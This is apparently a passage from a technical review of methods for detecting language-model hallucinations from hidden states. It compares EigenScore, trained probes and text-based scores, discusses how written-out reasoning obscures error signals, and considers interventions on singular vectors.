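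Chen and colleagues report a larger gap. They compare EigenScore with a version of SelfCheckGPT that measures the agreement between sampled answers using a separate encoder. With ROUGE-L labels, EigenScore was ahead by 0.017 to 0.056 in seven comparisons on CoQA and Natural Questions. They attribute this lead to both the hidden states and the log-determinant, but the comparison can't separate their effects. EigenScore also had the benefit of feature clipping, which changes the sampled answers.

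EigenScore's advantage over text-based scores also depends on which score it is compared with. On Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.681 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.729 for simple lexical similarity. In OpenHalDet, lexical similarity usually beat EigenScore. Li and colleagues conclude there that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

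Taken together, these results suggest that most of what spectral scores detect is disagreement between the texts.

### What hidden states add to the outputs

The hidden states may still contain more. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this with trained probes instead of spectra. They first built a strong baseline from everything available outside the network: the answer, its format and full text, the prompt, the token probabilities, and the agreement between samples. They then added the score from a probe on a layer 70% of the way through the model and measured the gain.

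The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and both tasks came from cybersecurity. One task was multiple choice. The other tested recall: the model had to give the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The table shows AUROCs. For the multiple-choice task, it uses the baseline with the fullest text. The last column shows the gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the baseline.

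| Task and model | Outputs and prompt | Hidden states alone | Both | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 17% |

Li, Ma and Wang stress that a probe can do well on its own yet add very little to a baseline, as in the recall task. But the recall baseline was already nearly perfect, and the hidden states closed a similar share of the remaining gap in all four cases. The recall task is also unusual because the same identifiers could appear in the training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the identifiers had an AUROC of 0.983, but it may largely have learned which identifiers exist.

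The results also show that a weak baseline can exaggerate the value of hidden states. Llama often explained its multiple-choice answers. Hidden states added 0.060 to the AUROC when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, but 0.039 when it also included Llama's full response.

The weights and the text completely determine a hidden state, but it can still give a simple classifier information that word counts lack. The weights contain what the model learned in training, and the hidden state makes some of that knowledge available in a form the classifier can use.

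### Information that probes use and spectra lose

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that hidden states can be used to predict several kinds of behaviour before the model generates its first token, including whether it will decline to answer or fail to follow a required format. At that stage, all samples for a given question share one hidden state, so the effective rank across samples is always 1, but a probe can still use the direction of that state.

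*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) among the evidence that hidden states encode the type of error, whether a question is answerable, and early signs of hallucination. It concludes that internal states contain information about reliability that the outputs don't express. This supports looking for uncertainty in hidden states, but it doesn't show that a spectrum captures it, because a spectrum omits the direction of those states.

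Semantic entropy probes, introduced by Kossen and colleagues in 2024, are closer in purpose to spectral scores. They predict semantic entropy from a hidden state, which avoids repeated sampling after training. According to *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025), the training labels are the semantic entropy of several sampled responses. Training therefore doesn't require known correct answers, but the probes, like semantic entropy itself, miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

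### How far probes generalise

A probe that works on one dataset may have learned something specific to that dataset. Li, Ma and Wang report that Orgad and colleagues found that probes had only a limited advantage on other datasets over a baseline using the model's logits.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer, so a detector can succeed by comparing texts. On one of these four, HaluEval, a control based only on word similarity to the reference answer had an AUROC of 0.98. A high AUROC from hidden states on such a dataset is therefore not evidence that hidden states contain information about the model's uncertainty.

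The other two datasets have no answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, SAPLMA and DRIFT reached AUROCs of about 0.91. Both are probes trained on labelled examples, and DRIFT uses differences between layers. All the methods that need no labels were near chance, including semantic entropy probes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu count INSIDE, which uses EigenScore, among these label-free methods, but they ran most of them on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. On RAGTruth, all 22 detectors had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57.

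The HaluBench result is good evidence that hidden states can help detect errors, but it may reveal little about how a model comes to make them. The dataset has the same 250 right and 250 wrong responses whichever model supplies the hidden states, so the tested models were apparently processing responses that other systems had generated. If so, each tested model served as a separate encoder, and the probe detected knowledge stored in that model rather than the reasoning that produced the response.

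It is also unclear whether probes trained on questions and answers would work for agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found no study that tested this, although it mentions one preprint that uses probes to stop agent runs likely to fail.

### What written-out reasoning does to the signals

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, can make wrong answers harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, first tested this on multiple-choice questions. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, written reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 90.5% to 97.7%. But the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from the probability the model gave its chosen option fell from 0.860 to 0.774.

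A likely reason is that the reasoning determines the answer before the model states it. Suppose a model's reasoning arrives at Leeds, York or Hull with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Once the reasoning names a city, the model repeats it in the last line with a probability close to 1. Resampling only that line ten times would give the same city each time, while resampling the reasoning as well would let the answers vary.

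Scores that compare complete samples should therefore be less affected. In one example, a model using written reasoning gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The right title, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of the 15 samples used for EigenScore.

In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors with three kinds of reasoning prompt, four models, four datasets and two ways of labelling answers. The AUROC fell in 440 of 768 cases, or 57%. The table adds up their published counts for seven of the detectors, and each of its two middle columns covers 48 cases. In-context sharpness is a score based on the model's internal activations. One version of SelfCheckGPT compares answers using an entailment model (NLI), and the other uses a prompted language model.

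| Score | Falls with word-matching labels | Falls with semantic labels | Total out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context sharpness | 41 | 27 | 68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompted | 40 | 28 | 68 |
| Perplexity | 41 | 23 | 64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Hidden score | 26 | 27 | 53 |
| EigenScore | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Attention score | 18 | 23 | 41 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that scores based on consistency between samples are more robust than those based on a model's internals. The counts support this only in part. EigenScore did fairly well, falling in half of the cases, but the attention score fell least often even though it uses a single response. The hidden score also fell slightly less often than the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT. Small and large falls count equally here, so the counts don't show which scores lose the most.

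Falls are also more common with word-matching labels (66% of the cases in the table) than with labels based on semantic similarity (53%). For perplexity, the counts are 41 and 23 respectively. Written reasoning changes the length and form of responses, and word matching is sensitive to both, so the labelling rule may account for some of the effect.

AUROC may also fall because reasoning corrects many of the errors where the model's uncertainty was easiest to detect. The remaining errors would then be harder to detect even if reasoning had no effect on the signal for any particular question. Ruling this out would require comparing questions that the model gets wrong both with and without written reasoning. Cheng and colleagues give one such example, in which a model wrongly answers both times that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer", but the detector's score is high without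 reasoning and only average with it.

They also find that the hidden scores of wrong answers cluster more tightly when a Llama model writes out its reasoning. They interpret the hidden score as a measure of the model's confidence in its output. But the score also depends on response length, so longer responses could explain part of this change.

### Spectra of reasoning traces

Some studies compute a spectrum from the written reasoning itself. *LoRi* (2026) takes the hidden states of all its tokens at every layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B and puts them into one matrix. The hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, but a relatively small number of directions accounts for most of the total. After training on programming problems with worked reasoning, the concentration was even stronger:

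| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed for 95% of the energy | 293.3 | 85.3 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the energy | 615.2 | 205.5 |
| Share of energy beyond the first 64 directions | 0.276 | 0.077 |

(Energy normally means the sum of the squared singular values.) Accuracy improved on three sets of programming problems, and *LoRi* suggests that the representations had become more structured. This is plausible, but *LoRi* compares two versions of a model rather than right and wrong solutions. If training also made the reasoning shorter or more uniform in style, that alone would make the spectrum more concentrated.

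*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) treats the hidden states of successive tokens as points on a curve. It uses the curve's effective dimension, along with measures of how the curve moves, to predict how hard a task is and whether the solution is correct. This could help detect incorrect solutions, but harder tasks may also lead to longer and more varied text, and a higher dimension could reflect that variety. The dimension also wouldn't identify which step went wrong.

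*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses a related measure, based on changes in the hidden states rather than a spectrum. The measure was designed to indicate reasoning, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it was higher for Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off than with it on. The paper's explanation is that the model packs its reasoning into fewer tokens when it can't write it out, while the longer text mixes reasoning with recalled facts. If so, the measure can't be used to compare the amount of reasoning across different tasks.

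### Inspecting singular vectors

The singular value decomposition also produces vectors that keep some of the content the singular values lose. Each singular value has a right singular vector, with one entry per answer, and a left singular vector, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. In the ideal case of Leeds, York and Hull, the right singular vectors have nonzero entries for six, three and one of the answers. These vectors show which answers belong together, but a person still has to read the answers to learn that they name cities.

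Real singular vectors rarely match individual answers this neatly. If a model gives two answers five times each, and their representations are perpendicular, the two nonzero singular values are equal, so the singular vectors are not unique. The directions for Leeds and York are one valid choice, and their scaled sum and difference are another.

Similar answers cause a different problem. Gruber and colleagues interpret the first eigenvector as the dominant semantic direction. In an idealised version of their film-industry example, where the right and wrong answers have a cosine of 0.6, the first eigenvector has a cosine of 0.94 with the wrong answer and 0.83 with the right one. It mostly represents what the two answers have in common, perhaps film-making in general. The second eigenvector represents the difference between them, which is what the model is unsure about, but its eigenvalue is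 only 0.19.

*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to identifying which content is uncertain, without using hidden states. It represents the sampled answers relative to a few anchor points in the embedding space and uses them to attribute uncertainty to individual answers. This helps a reader find the doubtful answer, but the embeddings come only from the text, so they give no information about the model's computation.

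### Matching directions to features and changing them

Researchers could interpret a left singular vector by comparing it with directions whose meaning they already know. For example, they could train a probe to distinguish statements about Leeds from statements about York and measure the cosine between the probe's direction and the singular vector. The vectors with the largest singular values may not be the most useful to examine, since the dominant directions that Holmström and colleagues found in some models didn't help identify a text's language.

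A match would still not show that the model uses the direction. Probes can detect information that plays no part in producing the answer, so the next step is to change the hidden state and see what happens. If $u$ is a singular vector of length 1, researchers can remove its component from a hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

They would then let the model continue from $h'$ and check whether the probabilities of Leeds and York change more than they do after removing a random direction with an equally large component. They would have to make the change before the model chooses its answer, so changing the last token's state, which EigenScore and effective rank use, would be too late.

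*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports a related intervention on maths word problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The intervention copies the hidden state of one token in the written reasoning into the last position of a second run, in which the model must answer the same question directly. The second run often gave the right answer, even when the original reasoning had led to a wrong one. The useful information was mostly in middle to late layers and in earlier tokens, and it was spread over more of the text when the reasoning was correct.

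This is much stronger evidence about reasoning than a spectrum provides, because changing the hidden state changed the answer. But the experiment transfers the whole vector, so it doesn't show which directions carry the solution or whether they have large singular values. The DRIFT probe in *PARALLAX* provides a single direction that researchers could use to steer a model, but that direction comes from labelled examples, not from a singular value decomposition. No one appears to have published interventions on the singular directions of sampled answers yet. Wang and colleagues describe using effective rank to study the real-world meaning of internal representations as a promising topic for further work.
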